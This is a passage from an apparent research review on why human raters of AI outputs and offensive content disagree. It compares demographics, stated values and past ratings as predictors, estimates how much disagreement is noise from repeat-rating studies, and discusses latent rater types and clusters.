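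General moral values have been easier to study with a large sample. D3's thousands of raters answered a 36-statement questionnaire covering six moral values, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Davani and colleagues found that people who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both differences were highly significant, while the country averages were not.

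Individual moral values appear to play a small role in judgements of offensiveness, although the D3 paper concludes that the role is crucial. Ratings in D3 have a standard deviation of about 1.35. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which would be large when most people score high on care, they would explain only about 1% of the variance in ratings. Individual differences make up 39.5% of that variance, so care would account for less than 3% of those differences. The country average for care had a larger coefficient (0.27) than the individual score, and probably missed significance because there are only 21 countries.

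Some of the 1% may not reflect moral values. In Davani and colleagues' analysis, one cluster of raters agreed strongly with all six kinds of moral statement. People who tend to choose high numbers on any five-point scale would score high on care and also rate comments as more offensive. But the coefficient is an average over all comments, so it would miss cases where people who value care react strongly to only some comments.

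The questionnaires that predict ratings well cover topics close to the subject of the items, such as attitudes to racism for anti-Black posts or party affiliation for political questions. This makes them less satisfying as explanations, because a person's attitude to racism and their reaction to a racist post are partly the same thing.

### Predicting one set of values from another

A stricter test is to predict people's opinions on one subject from their values on other subjects. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this for 480 World Values Survey participants from 12 countries. Fourteen language-model "experts" each summarised one part of a person's survey, either demographics or one of 13 areas such as religion, migration and economic values. Another model read the summaries and filled in the questionnaire as that person. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same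 side of the scale as the person's real answer, so "agree" was correct for someone who had chosen "strongly agree".

| Test | With demographics | Without demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries cover every area | 90.78% | 90.54% |
| Summary of the area in question removed | 57.4% | 54.8% |

The summaries in that test came from the same answers the model had to reproduce, so the change from 90.78% to 90.54% shows only that demographics add nothing when the answers are already in the prompt. That would be true however informative demographics were, which means the result is not strong evidence that they are redundant once a model knows someone's values. According to Wang and colleagues, the same result appeared in earlier work on IndieValueCatalog (2025), a dataset by Liwei Jiang and colleagues that turns survey answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death".

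When Wang and colleagues removed the relevant area of a person's values, accuracy fell to 57.4%, and removing demographics as well lowered it by another 2.6 points. So demographics contained some information that the twelve other areas of values did not. Nationality was one of the demographics and may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues didn't test demographics alone, so we can't compare the 2.6 points with the gain from adding values to demographics.

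Profiles built from IndieValueCatalog's statements reached 52.1% in this harder test, even though they contained much the same answers. How someone's values are presented to a model can therefore matter more than whether the model also receives their demographics. The summaries' advantage was largest in Britain (13.7 points) and almost zero in Egypt (0.1).

Values are also a poor guide to demographics. When the model inferred people's demographics from their values, it was right 40 to 59% of the time, depending on the country. Nationality was the easiest to infer, and education and age were among the hardest.

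### What remains unpredicted

Even with the best information in these studies, most of the uncertainty about a person's ratings remains. Up to 32 past answers reduced the model's loss in OpinionQA by 16%, and past ratings reduced it by 14% for toxicity and 16% for DICES. In OpinionQA, the probability the model typically gave to the actual answer rose from 37% to 44% as a result. Demographics and a value profile together did no better than the past answers.

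More ratings would help somewhat. In DICES, using 16 of a rater's past ratings instead of 8 raised the gain from 0.089 to 0.105 nats, and raters there have hundreds more. But the first eight provided most of the improvement, so additional ratings were already helping less.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest treating the loss that remains after a model is given a value profile as irreducible random variation. But some of what a profile misses must be stable and predictable, because in DICES the loss was smaller when the model was given 16 example ratings (0.563) than when it was given a profile (0.594). The model's own limits must account for some of the rest, since 58% of the loss in ValuePrism remained even when the model was given the exact value, right or duty it was supposed to judge by.

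## How much of the unexplained disagreement is noise

Even a model given a rater's demographics, values and past ratings can't predict the next rating with certainty. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from unobserved heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between raters that nobody recorded. The rest comes from people answering the same question differently on different occasions, because they click the wrong button, stop paying attention or change their minds. They may also read an ambiguous text as a joke one day and an insult the next, or express the same degree of approval as a 60 in the morning and an 80 in the afternoon. Information about who the rater is can't predict this variation.

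### What a second rating adds

Suppose raters split evenly over whether a post is hateful. Half of them may firmly believe that it is and half that it isn't, or nobody may have a view and everyone may be answering at random. Two raters disagree half the time in both cases, so one rating per person isn't enough to distinguish them. Asking everyone again would help, because people with firm views repeat their answers, while people answering at random change theirs half the time.

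Most real cases are somewhere in between. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that two people disagree about an item is twice the variance of the answers to it. The chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions is twice the variance due to noise. So:

stable share of disagreement = 1 − (chance that a person contradicts themselves ÷ chance that two people disagree)

If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time and each other 30% of the time, a third of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. That third includes all such differences, whether or not they are related to demographics.

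Self-consistency also limits how well any model can predict a rating. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference in every two-way choice, and each answer independently departs from it with probability e. If the rater answers the same question twice, the answers differ when exactly one departs from the preference, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If the two answers match 80% of the time, then 1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.8, and e is about 0.11. A model that predicted every preference correctly would therefore still get only about 89% of single answers right.

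The 89% limit holds only if all choices are equally prone to error. A rater who was certain about 60% of the choices and tossed a coin for the rest would also repeat 80% of all choices, but the best possible accuracy would be 80%. The true limit is between 80% and 89%.

Repeat ratings are an imperfect measure of noise. Raters who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, so the time between the two ratings matters. A sincere change of mind also counts as noise, and misreading the instructions the same way both times counts as a stable opinion.

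### Labels repeated after two weeks or more

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) describes a study in which speakers of German and English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check changed their own label 25.5% of the time. Two different people disagreed 35.8% of the time, so about 29% of the disagreement between people was stable.

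Remembering earlier labels probably did little to make raters consistent. Half of the texts came back in the other language, and people were slightly more consistent on those (76.9%) than on texts in the same language (72.3%). One rater had more influence on the result, repeating only 20% of their labels when random guessing would repeat about half. Perhaps this person mixed up the two answers in one of the rounds. Without this rater, average self-consistency would be 77%, and the stable share would rise to roughly 36% if agreement between raters stayed the same.

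Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, report a similar experiment in a version revised in 2025. Sixteen US crowdworkers completed four tasks twice, two weeks apart. Each task had 50 texts on which earlier raters had often disagreed. The last column applies the formula above to the published figures:

| Task | Same person agrees | Two people agree | Stable share of disagreement |
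|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 23% |

With so few raters and texts, each task's share could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, the task with the largest share is, surprisingly, a question of logic, where personal values should hardly matter. Raters may have settled on different ideas of what "contradiction" or "neutral" means and kept to them, so stable disagreement need not come from different values.

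Researchers seldom check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported this, over half of them about machine translation. In most of those where the interval between ratings is known, raters saw the items again within the same session, when they could still remember their answers.

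### AI responses judged twice

Repeat studies of preferences between chatbot responses are newer and smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, with one answer in each pair drawing on personal details. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated one "slightly better".

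With a repeat rate of 68%, the highest possible accuracy in predicting a single choice is between 68% and 80%. The 95% interval for the repeat rate runs from about 57% to 79%, even if we treat the comparisons as independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Fewer than 32% of the repeated choices were outright reversals, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change.

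A low limit on accuracy can make a model's predictions look worse than they are. The same researchers built a model that predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy for people who were not in its training data. People repeated such preferences 73.9% of the time, so the limit is between about 74% and 85%, and the model may have little room to improve.

PRISM-X has a human baseline, but it comes from a single sitting. Kirk and colleagues converted each person's scores for four conversations into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave in the same trial. The two rankings had the same favourite 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Their average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, so about 79% of pairs of models were in the same order in both, ignoring ties. Memory should have made people look consistent here. However, scoring and ranking are different tasks,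 so some mismatches may come from the format rather than from unsettled preferences.

The human baseline is a fairer standard for simulated raters. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about themselves. After reading the participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, which is about a third of the way from chance to the human baseline.

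*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found accidental repeats in the original PRISM data. In 683 cases, the same person had scored nearly identical prompts and responses, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

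Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion, and 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Four looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. They inferred these causes from the content and did not test what the raters were thinking. Another explanation is that people in PRISM saw several responses side by side, so a plain greeting might get 10 next to better replies and 100 next to worse ones.

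They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of score pairs differed by more than 30 points. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, so a developer could not reduce the noise by recruiting from particular groups.

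Inconsistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the overall judgement towards leniency. Part of this difference could be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

People may also not hold their choices firmly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often people would change their choice, since nobody compared the two responses again, and some explanations still fitted the original choice. But it does weaken one sign of stability in PRISM-X, where 92% of people endorsed the wishes they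 had written two years earlier, because people may readily endorse a reasonable statement they believe is their own.

Some judgements are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Agreement within one point is a looser standard than an exact match, but raters can also check similarity in the text, so mood may affect these ratings less.

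### Changes of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the decisions came up twice in every session, in shuffled form, so each person answered each one at least six times.

On average, 6 to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated decision departed from their usual answer. This estimates e directly and implies that people would repeat a choice about 89% to 68% of the time. People were least consistent on decisions that involved many trade-offs and on those that their other answers suggested they would find difficult. They were also somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer, which would be unexpected if carelessness were the main cause.

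Some of the inconsistency may reflect real changes in people's views. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many people came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the choices alone. But their design allows inconsistency within a session to be compared with inconsistency between sessions. People have little time to change their views within a session, so any extra inconsistency between sessions would be an estimate of real change.

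Inconsistency also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

### Disagreement about style

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement in preference data is not noise. They examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pair of responses: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

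| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. But their table describes only the responses, and a difference in length can divide raters in two ways. Some raters may always prefer short answers and others long ones, or every rater may be torn and choose differently from day to day. Nobody in the study judged a pair twice, so the data fit both explanations. They also give no frequencies for pairs on which raters agreed, and those responses may differ in length just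 as often.

A modest amount of noise could produce this much disagreement even if all raters had the same tastes. If raters repeat 80% of their choices, so that e is 0.11, four raters with identical preferences will fail to agree unanimously on 38% of pairs, almost exactly the rate in MultiPref. This doesn't show that noise is the cause, and leaving out pairs with only slight preferences probably removed some of the noise. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which is harder to attribute to indecision.

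A rater's taste for a style counts as a stable preference if it recurs. One could test this by estimating each rater's preference for longer answers from half of their choices and checking whether it predicts the other half. In PRISM-X, the prompted version gave noticeably shorter answers, but lasting differences between people explained little of who chose it after one response, so a lasting taste for brevity can't have strongly influenced those choices. When a prompt can be read in several ways, a rater has to guess what someone else wanted, and the guess may change even if the rater's tastes don't.

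A rater's stable preference for a certain style is useful to a developer adapting a chatbot to that person, but it makes the rater's choices a less reliable guide to which response is more accurate.

### Tracking raters across items

Noise and stable differences also affect the reliability of an evaluation differently. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real human ratings to simulate comparisons between two AI models. They drew one set of ratings as the human standard and another, from the same source, as the output of model A. Model B was the same as model A, except that they replaced 30% of its answers at random. They tested whether a given number of ratings was enough to show that A was better.

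One version of the simulation drew new raters for every item, and another kept the same raters throughout, as in a real study. With 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, comparing the most common verdicts gave a p-value of 0.019 with new raters and 0.045 with the same ones. When only 20% of model B's answers were replaced, 25,000 ratings were enough with new raters, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same ones. In the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, and accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

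If all disagreement were noise, it wouldn't matter who gave each rating. The results are therefore indirect evidence of lasting differences between raters, although the choice of comments in each batch may also contribute to the toxicity results. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. Their method can't show how large the noise is, because it reuses recorded answers and so treats a rater's slip as their opinion.

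### The share that is stable and personal

In the two repeat studies of hateful and offensive language, 19% and 29% of the disagreement was stable. Datasets without repeats can still give a minimum for the stable share if each person rated many items, because strictness that persists across items is not noise. For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, the earlier estimates imply that persistent strictness, including the part that demographics explain, makes up about 27% of the disagreement about the same comment. In D3, individual differences, country and region make up at least 43%. In DICES, the rater intercepts imply about 27% for a conversation on which raters are evenly split between "unsafe" and the other verdicts. These minimums leave out stable reactions to particular items.

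Roughly 20 to 40% of the disagreement about offensive or unsafe content therefore seems to be stable and personal. If recorded attributes explain 8% of the disagreement, the median in Hu and Collier's data, then noise would make up about 65 to 87% of the rest. The attributes would also explain 20 to 40% of the stable disagreement. That range is probably too high, because it combines different datasets and some of the attributes are attitudes. The earlier estimate for strictness within POPQUORN was only about 9%.

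No such estimate is possible for choices between chatbot responses. HUMAINE, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have no planned repeats, and raters' general strictness can't provide a minimum either, because it cancels out when they compare responses. PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* have some repeats, but people judged responses to their own questions, so there is little or no data on agreement between raters to compare the repeats with. DICES-350, DIVE and POPQUORN collected only one rating per person for each item, which also rules out a full estimate. The other half of DICES may hold some unused evidence, because 13 people took part in both rounds of rating the same 990 conversations and may have judged some of them twice.

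## Rater types inferred from choices

Repeat ratings can show that a disagreement lasts, but not whether the raters on each side belong to different latent types, such as people who prefer short answers and people who prefer thorough ones. Economists infer such types from people's choices with the latent-class choice model, which can also include demographics.

### The latent-class model

The model has two parts. The first gives the probability that a person with recorded characteristics x belongs to type k:

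P(type k | x) = exp(x′δ<sub>k</sub>) ÷ [exp(x′δ<sub>1</sub>) + exp(x′δ<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(x′δ<sub>K</sub>)]

The researcher chooses K, the number of types. The term x′δ<sub>k</sub> is a constant plus a weighted sum of the person's characteristics, and each type has its own weights. Only differences between the types' weights matter, so the researcher sets one type's weights to zero. If age has the same weight for every type, age does not help predict a person's type.

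The second part describes how the members of a type choose between responses A and B:

P(A over B | type k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(w<sub>k</sub>(B) − w<sub>k</sub>(A)))

Here w<sub>k</sub>(A) is how much type k values response A, which may depend on features such as its length or tone.

Researchers can't observe the types, so they estimate both parts together by finding the values that make everyone's recorded choices most probable. The evidence for types comes from patterns across each person's choices. If the people who pick the shorter answer in one comparison tend to pick the shorter answer in others too, two types will fit better than one. A dataset such as HUMAINE, with roughly one comparison per person, can't reveal such patterns.

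Once the model is fitted, the probability that a person belongs to type k is proportional to P(type k | x) multiplied by the probability of each of their choices under type k. Demographics give the initial probability of each type, which is then updated with each choice the person makes.

The model assumes that demographics affect choices only through type. If older members of a type choose differently from younger ones, the model may split the type in two and attribute the split to age. A researcher can check for this by letting the values w depend on demographics as well.

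### Demographics and choices in bits

Suppose there are two equally common types, and that 60% of the older half of raters belong to type 1, compared with 40% of the younger half. Before we know anything about a rater, our uncertainty about their type is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. When one type has probability p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub>(p) − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

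Knowing the rater's age moves the odds between the two types from 50:50 to 60:40. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, so age carries 0.03 bits of information about type. Suppose type 1 chooses response A over response B with probability 0.7, and type 2 with probability 0.3. Seeing one such choice, without knowing age, moves the odds from 50:50 to 70:30 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. The choice therefore carries 0.12 bits, about four times as much as age.

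| What we know about the rater | Types guessed correctly | Information about type |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 bits |
| Age | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| One choice | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Five choices | 84% | 0.45 bits |
| Five choices and age | 84% | 0.46 bits |

After five choices, age still adds a little information but never changes the best guess.

Age would explain even less in a regression on the choices themselves. Older raters would pick A 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and younger raters 46%. This 8-point gap explains only 0.6% of the variance in single choices, while type explains 16%. A demographic can therefore be clearly related to type and still explain almost none of the variance in what people choose.

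The fourfold advantage depends on the numbers in the example. If the two types pick A with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, one choice carries only 0.007 bits, a quarter of what age does. Choices between nearly identical chatbot responses may often be this uninformative. But a characteristic that moved the odds to 90:10 would carry 0.53 bits, more than five of the informative choices. Party might come close to that in a survey about politics.

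### Purchases, careers and gambles

Marketing researchers compared demographics with past choices decades ago, because companies often assumed that demographics identified similar customers. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996) calculated how much a seller would gain by tailoring coupons to each household. Their model gives each household its own preferences and lets the distribution of preferences depend on demographics. With a fairly short purchase history, tailored coupons produced 2.5 times the net revenue gain of giving everyone the same coupon. Even a single observed purchase raised the gain by 50%. In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) reported that demographics were of limited value.

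Rossi and colleagues used the same model to choose the coupons and to estimate the profit from them, so an error in the model could affect both. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of mayonnaise purchases. They counted profits only from store visits where the actual price matched the price that a targeting policy would have set, and gave more weight to prices that occurred rarely. The best policy earned 16.7% more than giving everyone the same coupon. Purchase histories improved profits a great deal and demographics only slightly. Several machine-learning models that used only demographics did worse than the uniform coupon.

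Smith and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its prices earned. Most comparisons of rater information measure prediction, so they may not identify the information that is most useful for choosing a response policy or a panel. A developer making either choice should test the information on that decision.

Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, used unobserved types to help explain the careers of a sample of young American men. Their model was a good fit to eleven years of records on the men's schooling, work, occupations and wages. Types can be difficult to infer from repeated choices. A man may stay in a trade because he was always suited to it, or because years of practice have made him better at it. Similarly, a rater who has marked ten conversations as unsafe may have settled on a strict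 reading of the instructions along the way, so a run of similar ratings doesn't prove that the rater started out as a different type.

The clearest figures for demographics come from *Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behaviour in a Broad Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2009), a study of 1,422 people from a representative Dutch internet panel. Each person made 28 to 56 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In one pair, the safer gamble paid €21 or €18, while the riskier one paid €54 or lost €9. Some people played for real money and others answered hypothetically.

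Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated each person's aversion to risk, aversion to losses, and preference for learning the outcome early or late, along with how often the person chose at random. Each estimate combines a part that depends on recorded characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and wealth, with an unobserved remainder. These two parts correspond to b·x(i) and u(i) in the sum for ratings.

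Many of the demographic differences were significant. Women and older people were more averse to risk, for example, and educated people less so. But 90% of the values predicted from people's characteristics fell in a range that covers less than 30% of the full distribution of risk aversion. If both distributions are roughly normal and have the same centre, the recorded characteristics explain at most about 5% of the variance in risk aversion.

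Knowing a person's choices as well as her demographics can make the model's estimates much more precise. For one woman, the model estimated the sure amount she would accept instead of a gamble that pays €25 or €65 with equal probability, or €45 on average. Using only her demographics, it put that amount between €33 and €48, with 80% probability. Adding her choices narrowed the range to between €37 and €40. Another woman seemed to answer almost at random, and her choices barely narrowed any of the estimates.

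Of the four quantities, the tendency to choose at random differed most between demographic groups. The typical person chose at random about 8% of the time, but the estimate was 40% for people over 65 with little education, income or wealth. Random answers pull a group's choices towards an even split, so a group that answers more randomly can appear to have weaker preferences than it does. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics explained little of the inconsistency in ratings of harm, but an analysis of rater types should still let the amount of noise vary between people.

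The published version, *Heterogeneity in risky choice behavior in a broad population* (2011), also concludes that a model must include unobserved differences between people to match the variety of their choices. In both the coupon and the gambling studies, the past choices were of the same kind as the ones being predicted, which gives them an advantage over demographics. Past choices might be a much poorer guide to choices of a different kind.

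### Clusters of raters

Sorensen and colleagues grouped raters into types using value profiles, short descriptions that a language model writes from a person's ratings. They sampled 100 profiles at random and used their prediction model to estimate how someone with each profile would rate each item. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was assigned the profile that best fit their ratings. Raters assigned the same profile form a cluster. Unlike many clustering methods, this one doesn't require raters to have judged the same items.

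Sorensen and colleagues tested the clusters by assigning new raters to them using some of each rater's ratings, then predicting the rest. The table shows what share of the usable information in past ratings the clusters kept, and which single demographic question best predicted ratings.

| Dataset | Information kept by clusters | Best demographic grouping | Clusters that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
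| DICES | 60% with two clusters | Country | Two |
| OpinionQA | 51% with two clusters | Political ideology | Four |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | At least 20% | Importance of religion | Four |
| ValuePrism | At least 20% | None recorded | – |

In DICES and OpinionQA, eight clusters predicted ratings about as well as an individual profile for each rater. Raters in the other two datasets, ValuePrism and the toxicity data, were harder to group. This is unsurprising for ValuePrism, whose "raters" are thousands of different values, rights and duties. The toxicity data come from real people, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a failure of their method from disagreement that is inherently hard to categorise.

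The comparison favours clusters, as it favoured value profiles, because a rater's own ratings determine their cluster. Each demographic grouping also uses only one question, so it leaves out what a combination of characteristics might add.

In OpinionQA, the two clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method had no information about anyone's politics. In DICES, the members of four clusters were spread almost evenly across every demographic group. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the most important differences between these raters do not follow demographics. They also cite two 2024 studies, by Vitsakis and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that grouped people by their responses and found that the groups cut across demographics.

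The even spread in DICES doesn't rule out a moderate link between clusters and demographics. This analysis used 160 raters, or about 40 per cluster, so the share of a cluster's members who belong to a given half of the population has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a 60:40 split could easily look even. In the example above, which has a split of that size, knowing a rater's age improves the prediction of a choice by only 0.003 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), while knowing their type improves it by 0.08. In DICES, all the demographics together improved it by 0.002 nats and the two clusters by roughly 0.06. The DICES values are close to what two types and a 60:40 demographic split would produce, even if demographics appear almost useless for prediction.

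Errors in assigning people to types also make the links between type and demographics look weaker. If a researcher infers each person's type from five choices, as in the example, and then compares the types' ages, 16% of people will be in the wrong type. A true split of 60:40 will look like 57:43, and age will seem less than half as informative as it is. The latent-class model avoids this by estimating the types and their link with demographics together. The error should be small in DICES, where each person gave hundreds of ratings, but it could be large in chatbot preference data with only a few choices per person.

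### Whether the clusters are types

A clustering method returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain no types. Sorensen and colleagues assigned each person to a cluster using some of their ratings, and these assignments improved predictions of the person's other ratings. The clusters must therefore reflect a lasting difference between people rather than just noise, but that difference may be less interesting than one in values.

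In DICES, the clusters seem to differ mostly in leniency, as the individual value profiles do. Sorensen and colleagues describe the difference between the two clusters as one of overall sensitivity to toxicity. A developer could use such clusters to identify strict raters, but a simple average of each person's past verdicts would work as well. With four clusters, one profile described raters for whom context and intent matter, which suggests a difference beyond strictness. The profiles in the toxicity data are also more specific, with details such as tolerance of profanity and discomfort with stereotypes. One could test how much this detail matters by comparing the clusters with a model that has only an intercept for each rater.

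A rater's leniency cancels out in a choice between two responses. In PRISM, one cluster of raters preferred simple answers and another preferred nuanced, comprehensive ones. This resembles the disagreement over length and detail that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in other preference data. The analysis used only about 8,000 choices from PRISM, so the PRISM clusters are much less certain than those in the larger datasets.

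The clusters could also be segments of a continuum. If strictness is normally distributed and a researcher splits the raters into a strict half and a lenient half, treating everyone in each half as identical still captures 64% of the variance in strictness. Four well-placed segments capture 88%, and eight capture 97%. When differences between raters are fairly small, the gain in prediction is roughly proportional to the variance captured, so two clusters could keep about 60% of the information in DICES even if raters don't fall into distinct types.

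Predictions improved in all four large datasets as the number of clusters rose. If the raters belonged to two uniform types, using more than two clusters would hardly have helped. The improvement is therefore evidence against exactly two types, but not against a larger number.

The same arithmetic may explain why the toxicity ratings were harder to divide. If people differ equally along three unrelated dimensions, such as their reactions to profanity, stereotypes and insults, splitting them into two halves along one dimension captures only 21% of the total variation. A low share may therefore mean that people differ in several ways at once, rather than that they have no stable differences.

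One way to test for distinct types is to plot people's scores and look for separate humps, but this requires many choices per person. With the two types in the example, the distribution of how often each person chose A has a single hump with five choices per person, a slight dip in the middle with six, and two clearly separate humps with twenty. Von Gaudecker and colleagues had at least 28 choices per person and still preferred a continuous distribution, because the behaviour seemed too varied for a small number of types to explain.

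### Tastes in faces and artworks

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested more directly whether people's tastes form groups. It used ten public datasets of judgements about faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, with about 20,000 raters in total. None of the datasets concern AI outputs, but the questions about raters are the same. Higashi's model summarises each person's taste in four numbers, estimated from as few as 10 to 20 judgements, and uses them to predict the person's other judgements.

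Learning a person's taste helped more with art than with faces. For artworks, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.43 to 0.55 when the model had 100 of a person's ratings. For the attractiveness of faces, it rose from 0.59 to 0.62 with 20 ratings.

The four numbers were poor predictors of people's backgrounds. Among 2,501 people who rated faces, the main difference was a preference for male or female faces. The numbers explained 71% of the variance in this preference, but predictions of a rater's combination of sex and sexual orientation based on them were correct only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four groups. If the groups were equally large and the errors evenly spread, that would amount to about 0.02 bits of information out of a possible 2. The link is surprisingly weak, since one would expect sex and orientation to affect which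 faces people find attractive.

For artworks, the main difference was a preference for abstract or figurative art. The numbers explained over 80% of the variance in this preference but did not predict people's age, sex or stated interest in art. In two other face datasets, Higashi could hardly recover people's race, sex or age from their judgments of how similar faces were. All these tests predict background from taste rather than the reverse. Each carries the same amount of information about the other, although a weak classifier could miss some of it.

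Higashi found a continuum rather than distinct groups in the artwork ratings. The 553 raters had a median of 383 ratings each for this analysis, so two well-separated types should have been visible, but scores on the main dimension of taste formed a single hump. Most people leaned the same way as the average rater, but the tail of the distribution extended past neutral, and 28% leaned the other way. Sorting these people into lovers of abstract and figurative art would separate many who have similar tastes.

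Higashi also simulated raters to see which structure would produce the pattern in the real data. A continuous spread of tastes reproduced it well, while a separate 10% of raters with reversed tastes did not. The simulation is less informative about two large types whose members vary so much that the types overlap, but such types would be hard to tell from a continuum and would predict ratings in much the same way.

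The share of people with unusual tastes also depended on who took part. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, 3% of them had tastes broadly opposite to their group's average, compared with almost 10% in the original sample. Learning a student's individual taste improved predictions by only about a quarter as much as it did in the original sample. The smaller number of students and ratings doesn't explain this, because similarly sized random subsets of the original raters still showed large differences.

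Higashi can't say whether the contrast comes from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. Recorded characteristics may therefore affect how much the people in a pool differ, even if they are poor predictors of any one person's taste. Similarly, when von Gaudecker and colleagues gave their gambles to 178 students, the range of risk aversion that contained 95% of the students contained only about two-thirds of the Dutch panel. Types found in a narrow pool of raters may leave out types that are common elsewhere.

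A person's position also varied by domain. The students rated fashion and landscapes as well as art, and those whose tastes went against the majority in one domain were no more likely than others to go against it in another. How closely someone followed the majority in general was somewhat more consistent across domains, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29. If raters of AI outputs are similar, a developer can't assume that a type inferred from someone's safety ratings will predict which style of answer they prefer.
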